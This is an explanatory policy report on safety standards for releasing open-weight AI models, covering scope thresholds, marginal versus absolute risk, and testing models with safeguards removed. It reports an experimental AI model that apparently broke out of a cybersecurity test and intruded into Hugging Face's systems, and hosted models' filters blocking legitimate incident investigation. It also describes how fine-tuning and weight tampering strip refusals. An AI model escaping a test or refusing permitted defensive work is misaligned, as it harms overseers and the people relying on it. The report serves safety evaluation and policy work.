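# Safety standards for releasing and studying open AI models, and their effect on policymakers

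## Open models, safety standards and the concerns of policymakers

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the capable ones now come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. A release standard is a shared, written set of requirements that a developer meets before and after publishing a model's weights, and none has yet been generally adopted. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from a Brussels think tank, found no common rule for when a developer should publish an advanced model. More than a year later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still found no consensus on how to manage the risks.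 Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that has a commercial stake in open release because it develops the GLM models.

### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and code that does arithmetic with them. The weights determine how strongly each part of an input influences the output. Before training, they are close to random and the model produces gibberish. During training, the model makes predictions about enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm measures the error in each prediction and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. Producing them costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment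 to which more than 100 experts contributed.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, or a ministry might adapt one to a minority language. Because the weights already encode general ability, a short run is enough to change the model's behaviour, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. These learned refusals are one kind of safeguard, which is any measure, in the weights or around them, meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further fine-tuning.

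The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers. It can filter users' requests and the model's answers, keep logs, suspend accounts and quickly replace the model with a corrected version.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although journalists and companies often use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The developer may withhold data it cannot share if it describes that data fully. Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition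 because their licence restricts use and Meta withholds the training code.

The requirement that an open-source model be usable "for any purpose" is awkward for safety, because a model whose licence forbids weapons work doesn't qualify. Such bans may have little effect in practice, however. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence explicitly prohibited it.

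The scale below adapts one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The last column shows how much control the developer keeps at each step.

| Form of access | What a user can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted application (Midjourney v7) | Send requests through one app or website | Filter, log, correct or withdraw the model |
| Programming interface, or API (Claude 4) | Send requests from the user's own software | The same |
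| Fine-tuning through an API (GPT-5) | Adapt the model on the provider's machines | The same, and screen the training examples |
| Weights for download (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Run, copy, modify and republish the model | Publish a newer version; try to enforce a licence |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions (BLOOM) | Also study and repeat the training | The same |
| Weights, data and code, without restrictions | All of this, for any purpose | Publish a newer version |

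Control drops sharply at the fourth row. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only its weights, although training data and code help scientists reproduce it. A release standard therefore has to apply from that row down, whatever the developer calls the release.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Tse and colleagues note that a company can open a closed model at any later date but can never close an open one. Hosting platforms, the sites from which people download models, can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but not a determined person who kept a copy or finds one elsewhere. Open models are also harder to repair, because the developer must publish a new version and depend on others to adopt it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user at once. Whatever testing reveals after release therefore comes too late for that model,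 which is the main argument for testing thoroughly beforehand. This is not by itself an argument for withholding the model, because delay also postpones every benefit of openness.

The developer of an open model also cannot see how people use it, watch for patterns of abuse, or trace an incident back to a user. Anyone running the model privately can remove the hidden marks that identify AI-generated text or images. Tse and colleagues concede that providers of closed models have only a narrow view of what their customers do. Still, a provider that notices an account repeatedly requesting malware can close that account.

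People can also remove the safeguards. The filters around a hosted service are not included in the download, and fine-tuning undoes refusals in the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, the best-known hosting platform, carries thousands of "uncensored" models, including hundreds made from gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. These are derivative models, modified copies that someone other than the developer publishes or uses. Some lose their safeguards by accident, when a user fine-tunes on harmless data and unknowingly weakens the refusals. The largest models need a great deal of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues attribute the risk at the frontier mainly to well-resourced actors. But a single such actor could make an unsafe derivative and publish it for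 everyone else.

Attackers still often use prompts to get past closed models' safeguards, and they could also steal the weights, although nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025. Open and closed models therefore differ in degree on safeguards, but much more fundamentally in whether developers can recall a model and see how people use it.

### What openness makes possible

Anyone can inspect an open-weight model. Outside researchers can look for bugs and biases and compare a developer's claims with the model's actual behaviour. They can also attack it with the tools a real adversary would have, which is a more realistic test than probing a hosted service from outside. Having more people examine a model makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a serious flaw. But attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models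 share.

Some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, need access to its weights and internal activity, which an API rarely exposes. Open weights also let other laboratories repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, though they cannot repeat its training without the data and code. Providers give some researchers special access to closed models. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* cites Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, as saying that such access is much harder to get for academics who study offensive capabilities than for those who work on defence. Researchers learned much of what they know about removing safeguards by studying open models.

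An organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its data to anyone. This matters to hospitals and law firms with confidential records, and to governments that want to keep data under national control. Models that run locally also work without a reliable internet connection, and users can adapt them in ways that a provider has no commercial reason to, such as supporting a language with few speakers.

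Open weights also make it cheaper to enter the market, because a newcomer can build on a model that cost someone else hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers are using these models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures that Hall cites. OpenRouter's customers shop around among models, so its figures probably overstate these models' share of the whole market. There is little evidence on the wider economic effect. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and had to argue by analogy from open-source software, which by one estimate contributes about 2.2% of national GDP in the long run.

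The clearest case of defensive use comes from Hugging Face, where an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own infrastructure. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without sending the attack data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

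The case is weaker evidence for open models than enthusiasts might think. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could remove the first obstacle by giving vetted defenders accounts with looser filters, but defenders would still have the second reason to use a local model, which is to keep the evidence confidential. The attack itself is not evidence against open weights either, since the intruder, according to Hall, was an experimental OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test.

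### Norms, standards, certificates and laws

The usual definition of a standard comes from two international bodies, ISO and IEC. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, quotes it as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A safety standard is one whose requirements aim to reduce harm. People often use "standard" more loosely, for anything from a company's good habits to an act of parliament, and the difference matters to whoever has to comply. For example, a requirement that developers test a model with its safeguards removed before publishing it can take four forms.

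- **A voluntary norm** is a practice that developers follow because they think it right or because their peers expect it. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 and fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to learn the worst case. It published the model after concluding that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than what already existed. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests, and nobody had a rule to hold them to.
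- **A technical standard** writes the practice down. It would specify how much retraining the testers attempt, on which tasks, and what result counts as a failure, so that two laboratories testing the same model reach comparable answers.
- **A certification** adds a witness. In ISO's *Conformity assessment*, it means written assurance from an independent body that a product or process meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards and leaves certification to others.
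- **A law** compels. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers, and a voluntary code of practice offers them one way to show that they comply.

Adopting standards is usually voluntary, as NIST notes, but governments can write them into regulation and buyers can write them into contracts. NIST also warns that standards written ahead of the science may be unhelpful or even incoherent. In 2024 it judged testing methods, risk management and incident response ready for standards, but found that certification and similar checks needed more scientific work. That assessment is now more than two years old, but evaluators still struggle to measure reliably how well a safeguard withstands attack, which limits how much assurance a certificate based on such tests can provide.

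### What policymakers worry about

Misuse is the concern that a release standard addresses most directly. Officials fear that open models will help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons, and they have little time to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, as Hedlin reports. A standard can require developers to check models for such abilities before release and withhold any that have them. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. A known weakness of this measure is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over a series of releases. A standard that covers only the model also misses part of the danger. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at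 Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives.

Derivative models raise a different concern, because nobody can track them once they spread. A standard can partly address this by setting the expectation that developers document what they release and that honest modifiers name the model they started from. It can also give hosting platforms grounds for removing copies made to cause harm. However, it can't stop someone from modifying a model in private.

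It is also unclear who should be responsible for the harm when one party publishes a model, a second strips its safeguards and a third uses it in a crime. Only legislatures and courts can settle that. A standard can help them by describing what a careful developer does. Judges can then measure conduct against it, and legislatures can make legal protection conditional on following it. Some American lawmakers want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill that would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

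Concern about foreign models involves both safety and strategy. Chinese laboratories have become the world's default source of open weights, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The safety question is whether those laboratories test their models adequately. A shared standard could help if they adopt it, and Z.AI's part in writing a risk framework suggests that at least one of them sees some value in the idea. The strategic question is which country supplies the technology that everyone else builds on. Safety requirements can't settle that, so governments turn to industrial policy or trade law. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that even export controls work only at certain chokepoints once the weights are public.

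The last concern, dependence on a few companies, is a reason against restricting open models. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies, and he doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious actors elsewhere. A safety standard cannot end this dependence and can make it worse if only the largest developers can afford to comply, so any decision to impose a requirement should take its cost into account.

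Anyone drafting a release standard must first decide which models it covers and where its thresholds lie, because every later duty depends on those decisions. The standard then needs to cover testing a model with its safeguards removed, choosing safeguards that survive modification, and releasing the model in stages with proper documentation. After release, researchers need rules for studying open models and for reporting flaws and incidents. Someone must also write the standard and check that developers comply. Evaluating the standard requires looking at the record of comparable standards in open-source software and biology, the harms that no release standard can prevent, and whether policymakers act differently once a standard exists.

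## Deciding which models the standard covers and where its thresholds lie

Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues found that even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others. A standard that placed the same duties on every developer would either overburden student projects or require far too little from developers of the most capable models. Drafters therefore have to choose a trigger, the property that brings a model within scope, and then set thresholds that determine what the developer may do with it.

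### Choosing the trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines thresholds as simple decision rules that compare a measured quantity with a fixed value and place heavier duties on whatever exceeds it. Risk usually rises gradually, so any threshold will separate some models that are nearly alike. The report suggests judging a threshold by how early anyone can know the quantity, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Timing matters especially for open weights, because a duty that begins after publication cannot keep a dangerous model off the internet. This rules out thresholds based on user counts, which the EU uses for very large online platforms, because users can be counted only after release.

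Regulators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts by counting roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. Few universities could pay for such a run, so a compute threshold exempts nearly all academic work without anyone having to apply.

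However, compute is only loosely related to danger. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, that a developer can reach frontier capability while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and letting the model compute for longer on each answer. With open weights, whoever runs the model decides how much computing power to use on each answer. Regulators also looked first at pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, has since become more important.

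Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated quickly. Training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and at that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it. Regulators also have no independent way to verify the compute that developers report. Publishing the weights helps only a little, because it reveals the number of parameters but not the amount of training text.

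Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) responds to the researcher Sara Hooker, who warned that such thresholds quickly become obsolete, mainly by arguing that she misjudged what they should be used for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says they should be used as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and should never decide a high-stakes question by themselves. The California report reached the same conclusion, so a drafter can treat it as common ground.

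A threshold based on developer size, such as headcount or revenue, protects small firms most directly, but it is the least suited to open weights because the danger of a published model does not depend on how many people work for its publisher. DeepSeek was a small company when it released R1, and by headcount so were Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A size threshold would miss such firms and cover large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

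Measured capability fits the standard's purpose much better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already tie their internal safety measures to capability thresholds, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Open weights make this trigger easier to verify, because outsiders can download the model and repeat the test. But nobody knows the result until training is over, and if capability were the only trigger, a university group would have to pay for expensive tests to prove that it was exempt. General benchmarks are cheaper but can mislead. Özcan and colleagues observe that in July 2025 DeepSeek's R1 outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on an aggregate benchmark. Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as potentially useful to weapon-makers, but the aggregate score could not show whether R1 posed the same risk.

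Tse and colleagues' framework covers only open models whose capabilities in risk-relevant domains approach or match the current best. The threshold rises as models improve, and it exempts most of the open ecosystem, including almost every academic and small developer. But a model able to help with a serious attack could fall out of scope merely because better models had appeared, even though it would be no less dangerous than before.

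| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Academic and small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Expensive models, before training starts | Efficient or specialised models; extra computing at the time of use | Nearly always exempt |
| Developer size | Large companies, dangerous or not | Small firms with powerful models | Exempt, however dangerous the model |
| Measured capability | Models that can do a dangerous task | Dangers that nobody tests for | Exempt once they have paid for a test |
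| Closeness to the frontier | The most capable models of the day | Older or weaker models that remain dangerous | Exempt unless they match the leaders |

A drafter can combine triggers. Under the least burdensome arrangement, developers first check a model's compute and its scores on a few public benchmarks. Models that fall well short on both are exempt, and the rest must undergo dangerous-capability tests. Specialised biology models need a separate trigger because they can be risky without being large or generally capable, and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests additional thresholds for particular kinds of risk. Whoever maintains the standard must also be able to change the metric as well as the threshold. The AI Act has some of this flexibility. The Commission can consider a model's benchmark results or its number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the compute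 threshold misses.

The standard must also assign responsibility for derivative models. Tse and colleagues explain that under the EU's code of practice, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A release standard could adopt the same rule. A student who fine-tuned a covered model on a regional dialect would then have no obligations, while a company that gave it much stronger hacking skills would have to test it again.

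### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Once a model is in scope, the standard needs thresholds for decisions about its release. Tse and colleagues adopt "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which give early warning, from a general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Lab. The lines cover cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Tse and colleagues set no numerical cut-offs of their own, but they add four dimensions for judging how much extra margin an open model needs.

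Deployment environment means where people run the model and under what oversight. A provider can impose consistent conditions on a hosted model, but an open one may end up in a hospital, a bank or a private project that no regulator knows about. Threat source means whoever or whatever could set off the harm, including human error and misaligned behaviour by the model itself. Publishing a model's weights exposes it to all four groups that Tse and colleagues distinguish for deliberate misuse: ordinary users who rely on ready-made jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams that can fully retrain a model, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's.

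Enabling capability covers the abilities that make a particular harm possible. The assessor looks above all for bottleneck capabilities, those that most directly determine whether an attack can succeed. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It is higher when, for example, DNA suppliers screen orders or software companies patch quickly. Environment, threat source and capability together determine a society's exposure, and the model crosses the threshold when that exposure exceeds the society's resilience.

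Assessing a model on the four dimensions takes judgement, since none of them has a unit. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model, which is a serious weakness in a standard that developers are supposed to share. Tse and colleagues also accept that, because societies differ in resilience, the same capability may be tolerable in one and intolerable in another. But a developer cannot publish weights only in well-prepared countries, so a standard would have to specify whose resilience counts, and the cautious choice would be that of the less prepared countries.

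The framework treats open models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than hosted ones. The provider of a hosted model can reduce the risk with filters, monitoring and account bans. An open model lacks those controls, and more people can modify it. Assessors should therefore judge an open model by the greatest capability a well-resourced actor could reach by fine-tuning it. Tse and colleagues allow that thresholds might rise over time if the open community proves good at finding threats.

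A drafter who adopts both parts of that advice should avoid counting the same risk twice. If testers have already removed the safeguards, the test score includes the risk that someone else will remove them. A lower threshold then needs other grounds, and the inability to monitor users or recall the model provides good ones.

Assessors then place the model in one of three zones, each of which leads to a release decision.

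| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Publish the weights, with documentation, baseline safety practices and monitoring through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take specific measures | Restrict access or release in stages, for instance to vetted researchers or through an API while evaluation continues |
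| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release until a new evaluation |

The yellow zone is harder to apply to open models than to hosted ones. A hosted model can stay yellow permanently while its provider monitors it, but an open model can stay yellow only until full publication, when access restrictions no longer work. Before a developer moves from restricted access to public weights, it therefore needs evidence that would justify a green classification. Otherwise, the delay has only postponed the risk. If assessors move a model into the red zone after its release, platforms, defenders and governments can only limit the damage.

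### The tiers of *Beyond the Binary*

Özcan and colleagues also want openness to depend on safety, but they organise their proposal around levels of access rather than zones of risk. Most models would stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefit, only credentialed researchers could download it, through a verified-access programme like the UK Biobank's for genetic data. Others could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the raw weights. A model that no tier could make safe would stay unpublished.

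Both proposals leave the thresholds between these tiers for government AI safety institutes to set with specialists in fields such as biology, so in that respect neither is ready to use. They differ more on the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would allow an advanced model to be opened only if there is credible evidence that its developer can mitigate the risks, so uncertainty counts against release. Tse and colleagues would suspend release when a model crosses a red line. Elsewhere they tell developers to weigh added risk against added benefit, and the result depends partly on the developer's own tolerance for risk. This approach is easier for a company to accept, but also easier for it to interpret in its own favor.

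Verified downloads can also leak, a risk that sandboxes avoid. When Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved users in 2023, the weights soon spread beyond them. One leak amounts to an open release, so the verified tier suits models whose publication would be regrettable but not disastrous. Researchers would have to study more dangerous models in a sandbox.

### Marginal risk and absolute thresholds

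Neither proposal fully settles whether to judge a model by its capabilities or by the risk it adds. The second approach draws most on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines marginal risk as the risk of intentional misuse that open models add compared with closed models or existing technologies such as web search. To estimate it, an analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that these six had not shown an added risk, but did not conclude that they were wrong.

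They also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They found it low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They found it considerable for fake intimate images, because open image models could depict specific people, ran on a laptop or even a phone, and had already caused documented harm. They reached the finding on vulnerabilities in February 2024, assuming that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the analysis needs to be repeated before anyone relies on that finding.

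A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. A new model may add a great deal of risk compared with web search but almost none compared with an open model released a month earlier. Comparing it with a closed model is harder because the analyst has to assess how well the provider's safeguards work in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk. But Kapoor and colleagues had warned that their method was not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It does not compare benefits with risks, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

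An absolute threshold sets a limit on the risk itself, meaning the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, or on a capability used as a proxy for that risk. The limit does not depend on what is already available, so it stays the same when a competitor publishes something.

The choice between measuring marginal risk and setting an absolute threshold has already mattered. In August 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the kind of practical know-how a weapon-maker would need. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well. These results are reassuring about marginal risk, but someone applying an absolute threshold would have started from the fact that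 the best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures here are invented. Suppose testers remove a model's safeguards, using methods the next section covers, and score its help with dangerous laboratory work from 0 to 100. The best open model available scores 54, and a developer wants to publish a new one that scores 58.

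The marginal rule permits release if the new model scores no more than 5 points above the best existing open model. The absolute rule puts scores below 60 in the green zone, 60 to 69 in the yellow zone, and 70 or more in the red zone. The new model scores 4 points above the best existing open model and stays below 60, so both rules permit full release. Four more developers then each improve on the previous model by another 4 points.

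| Release | Score | Gain over best earlier open model | Marginal rule | Absolute rule | Gain over the original 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | +4 | Publish | Green: publish | +4 |
| 2 | 62 | +4 | Publish | Yellow: restrict or stage | +8 |
| 3 | 66 | +4 | Publish | Yellow: restrict or stage | +12 |
| 4 | 70 | +4 | Publish | Red: suspend | +16 |
| 5 | 74 | +4 | Publish | Red: suspend | +20 |

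The marginal rule produces the same result five times while the best open model's score rises by 20 points. If the rule allows a gain of *d* points and the first baseline is *b*, the score can reach *b* + *nd* after *n* releases. The rule therefore sets no ceiling on the score, even though every developer can truthfully report that its own model added little.

The absolute rule can also work badly. Suppose a company that ignores the standard publishes a model scoring 76, and a company that follows the standard then wants to publish one scoring 70. The absolute rule would suspend the weaker model. This would barely hinder attackers, who can download the stronger one, but the public would lose any advantages the weaker model had in price, privacy or language coverage. The marginal rule would permit the release, which seems like the better decision in this case.

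Small gaps are also hard to measure. On a test with 200 independent questions, a score near 58 has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5, so a 4-point gain could easily be chance. Testing both models on the same questions reduces the error, but the marginal rule still depends on two uncertain scores, while the absolute rule depends on one. Under either rule, the standard has to specify how much uncertainty it tolerates and whether a borderline result counts for or against release. It should also allow for equal gains in score adding different amounts of harm, since a 4-point gain that takes a model past a bottleneck may matter more than the previous 12 points.

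### Answering the accumulation objection

Defenders of the marginal rule can correctly reply that, for a single decision taken alone, its baseline is accurate however far it has risen. Once the fourth model is public, withholding the fifth prevents only the last 4 points of harm. But the fourth release also raised the baseline for the fifth, and a full account of the fourth release's effects would include the later releases it made permissible.

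Another reply is that defences improve too. If laboratories, suppliers and software companies adapt between releases, a model that scores 74 in two years may be no more dangerous than one that scores 58 today. This is why Kapoor and colleagues include the ease of defence and Tse and colleagues include resilience. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks, so a developer who relies on this argument should have to show which defence has improved and by how much.

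The drafter could instead freeze the baseline and require every model to stay within 15 points of the original 54. Releases 1 to 3 would then pass and release 4 would fail. This repairs the marginal rule by turning it into an absolute one, with a ceiling of 69. Setting the ceiling this way is still useful, because the drafter has to justify it as an increase over conditions people know. Tse and colleagues suggest something looser, that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold. For open weights, such a review has to happen before the limit is near, because it cannot undo the releases that prompted it.

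The stronger design uses both measures for different purposes, as Tse and colleagues already partly do. Their red lines can stop a release, while a model's position relative to the closed frontier determines how much scrutiny it gets. A model that exceeds the frontier gets intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that matches it gets standardised tests, and one that falls well below it gets lighter checks.

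A standard built this way still needs a rule for red-zone models that add nothing to what attackers can already download. One option is a narrow exception that permits release only if the new model scores no higher than an open model already in wide circulation. After the rogue release at 76, the model scoring 70 could be released, but one scoring 77 could not. Companies that follow the standard would then never themselves raise the level of danger above the red line, though they could still release more dangerous models after companies that ignore the standard have done so.

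## Testing the model with its safeguards removed

A threshold is useful only if developers compare it with the score of the model that attackers will have. Developers usually test the version they plan to publish, but attackers can use any version they can make from it. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained the refusals away and gave the model extra training in biology. The modified copy scored above 20%, the team's rough baseline for human experts.

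### Why the shipped model gives only a lower bound

A release decision requires knowing the highest score on a dangerous task among all the versions of a model that an attacker could produce with a fixed budget. The attacker can leave the model unchanged, so the shipped model's score is a lower bound on that maximum. Each modified version that the developer builds and tests can raise the lower bound, but testing never produces an upper bound, since an untested version may score higher. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Mila institute, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous. A low score is much weaker evidence of safety, because the testers may not have tried hard enough.

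In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that no search, however clever, can cover every possible prompt, because prompts of 20 tokens alone far outnumber the particles in the known universe. They propose that evaluators also tamper with the model by changing its weights or internal activity, much as engineers test a building under loads well beyond those it will carry.

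To compare the two approaches, the researchers applied eight methods of "unlearning", training meant to erase hazardous biology knowledge, to a small Llama 3 model. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table shows the share of multiple-choice biology questions that some of the models answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

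| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| After representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| After erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| After tamper-attack resistance training | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only prompts would have reported that representation rerouting had erased the knowledge, but tampering recovered nearly all of it. The model in the last row was the most resistant, but it could barely write fluent text. Tampering also took less computation than the leading prompt attacks. Fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompts did, so Che and colleagues suggest using it as a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve. That would make it useful for closed models too. However, their evidence comes from one small model, and the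 difference may not be the same size in larger ones.

An evaluation also covers only one set of weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, removing a model's safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing, and no mechanism exists for evaluating the modified model before people use it. Each new generation of copies can differ more from what the developer tested. In a pilot study of terrorist misuse, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models that someone had altered to stop them refusing requests, which a test of the original models would not have shown.

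### The safety gap and model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turned the difference between intact and stripped models into a number. Their organisation, the research non-profit FAR.AI, published software that removes a model's safeguards and tests it before and after. The ideal test would put realistic dangerous requests to the model and have experts mark the answers, but no such public test exists and publishing one would itself be risky. The toolkit instead multiplies two things that are easier to measure:

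*effective dangerous capability = accuracy on related harmless questions × rate of compliance with dangerous requests*

The safety gap is this product for the stripped model minus the same product for the intact one.

The tests covered two model families, Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). Intact models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while models stripped of their safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Suppose that every intact model complied 4% of the time and every stripped one 95%, and that a model's score is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate. The intact scores would be almost identical, at about 0.02 for the smallest Llama model and 0.03 for the largest.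 But the gap between intact and stripped scores would grow from 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.04), or about 0.50, for the smallest model to 0.85 × 0.91, or about 0.77, for the largest. Tests of intact models are therefore most misleading for the largest models, which are the main focus of a release standard.

The measure is crude, since a model that guessed at random on four-option questions and agreed to every request would score 0.25 despite knowing nothing. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product overstates the danger if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones that stand in for them. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

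A drafter should also set the limit on the stripped model's score, not on the gap between that score and the intact model's. A developer could close the gap by publishing a model that never refuses, which would be just as dangerous as a stripped one. The gap is useful for showing how much danger the safeguards hide from a reader who relies on the intact model's score.

### The evaluation in order

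A standard can require developers to carry out a worst-case evaluation in six steps.

1. The developer chooses the harm domains and gives reasons for leaving others out. Reasonable people differ here. Tse and colleagues omit loss of control from their list of risks that open release makes worse, for lack of substantial evidence, although their red lines cover it. Readers can easily mistake an untested domain for a safe one, so the omissions should be as visible as the results.
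2. The developer describes the attacker it has in mind, with a budget, skills and access to data, and builds the variants that such an attacker could build. One variant should comply with dangerous requests. Another should have further training in the dangerous domain itself, because removing refusals exposes only the abilities a model already has. The developer keeps the weights of both private.
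3. Testers measure the shipped model and the variants on the same tasks with the same tools. They keep test questions out of the training material and report the margin of error. They also check general ability, since clumsy modification can damage a model and make it look safer than it is. *TamperTest*, a newer testing tool, measures a model throughout fine-tuning as well as before and after, which could catch a dangerous version that appears partway through.
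4. Testers run the strongest available open models, a leading closed model and, where possible, human experts on the same tasks.
5. Outside evaluators repeat the work. They need the modified variants, or the weights and enough time to build their own. Giving them the shipped model through an API only repeats the test that was inadequate in the first place.
6. The developer applies a decision rule that it wrote before seeing the scores, and publishes the rule with the result.

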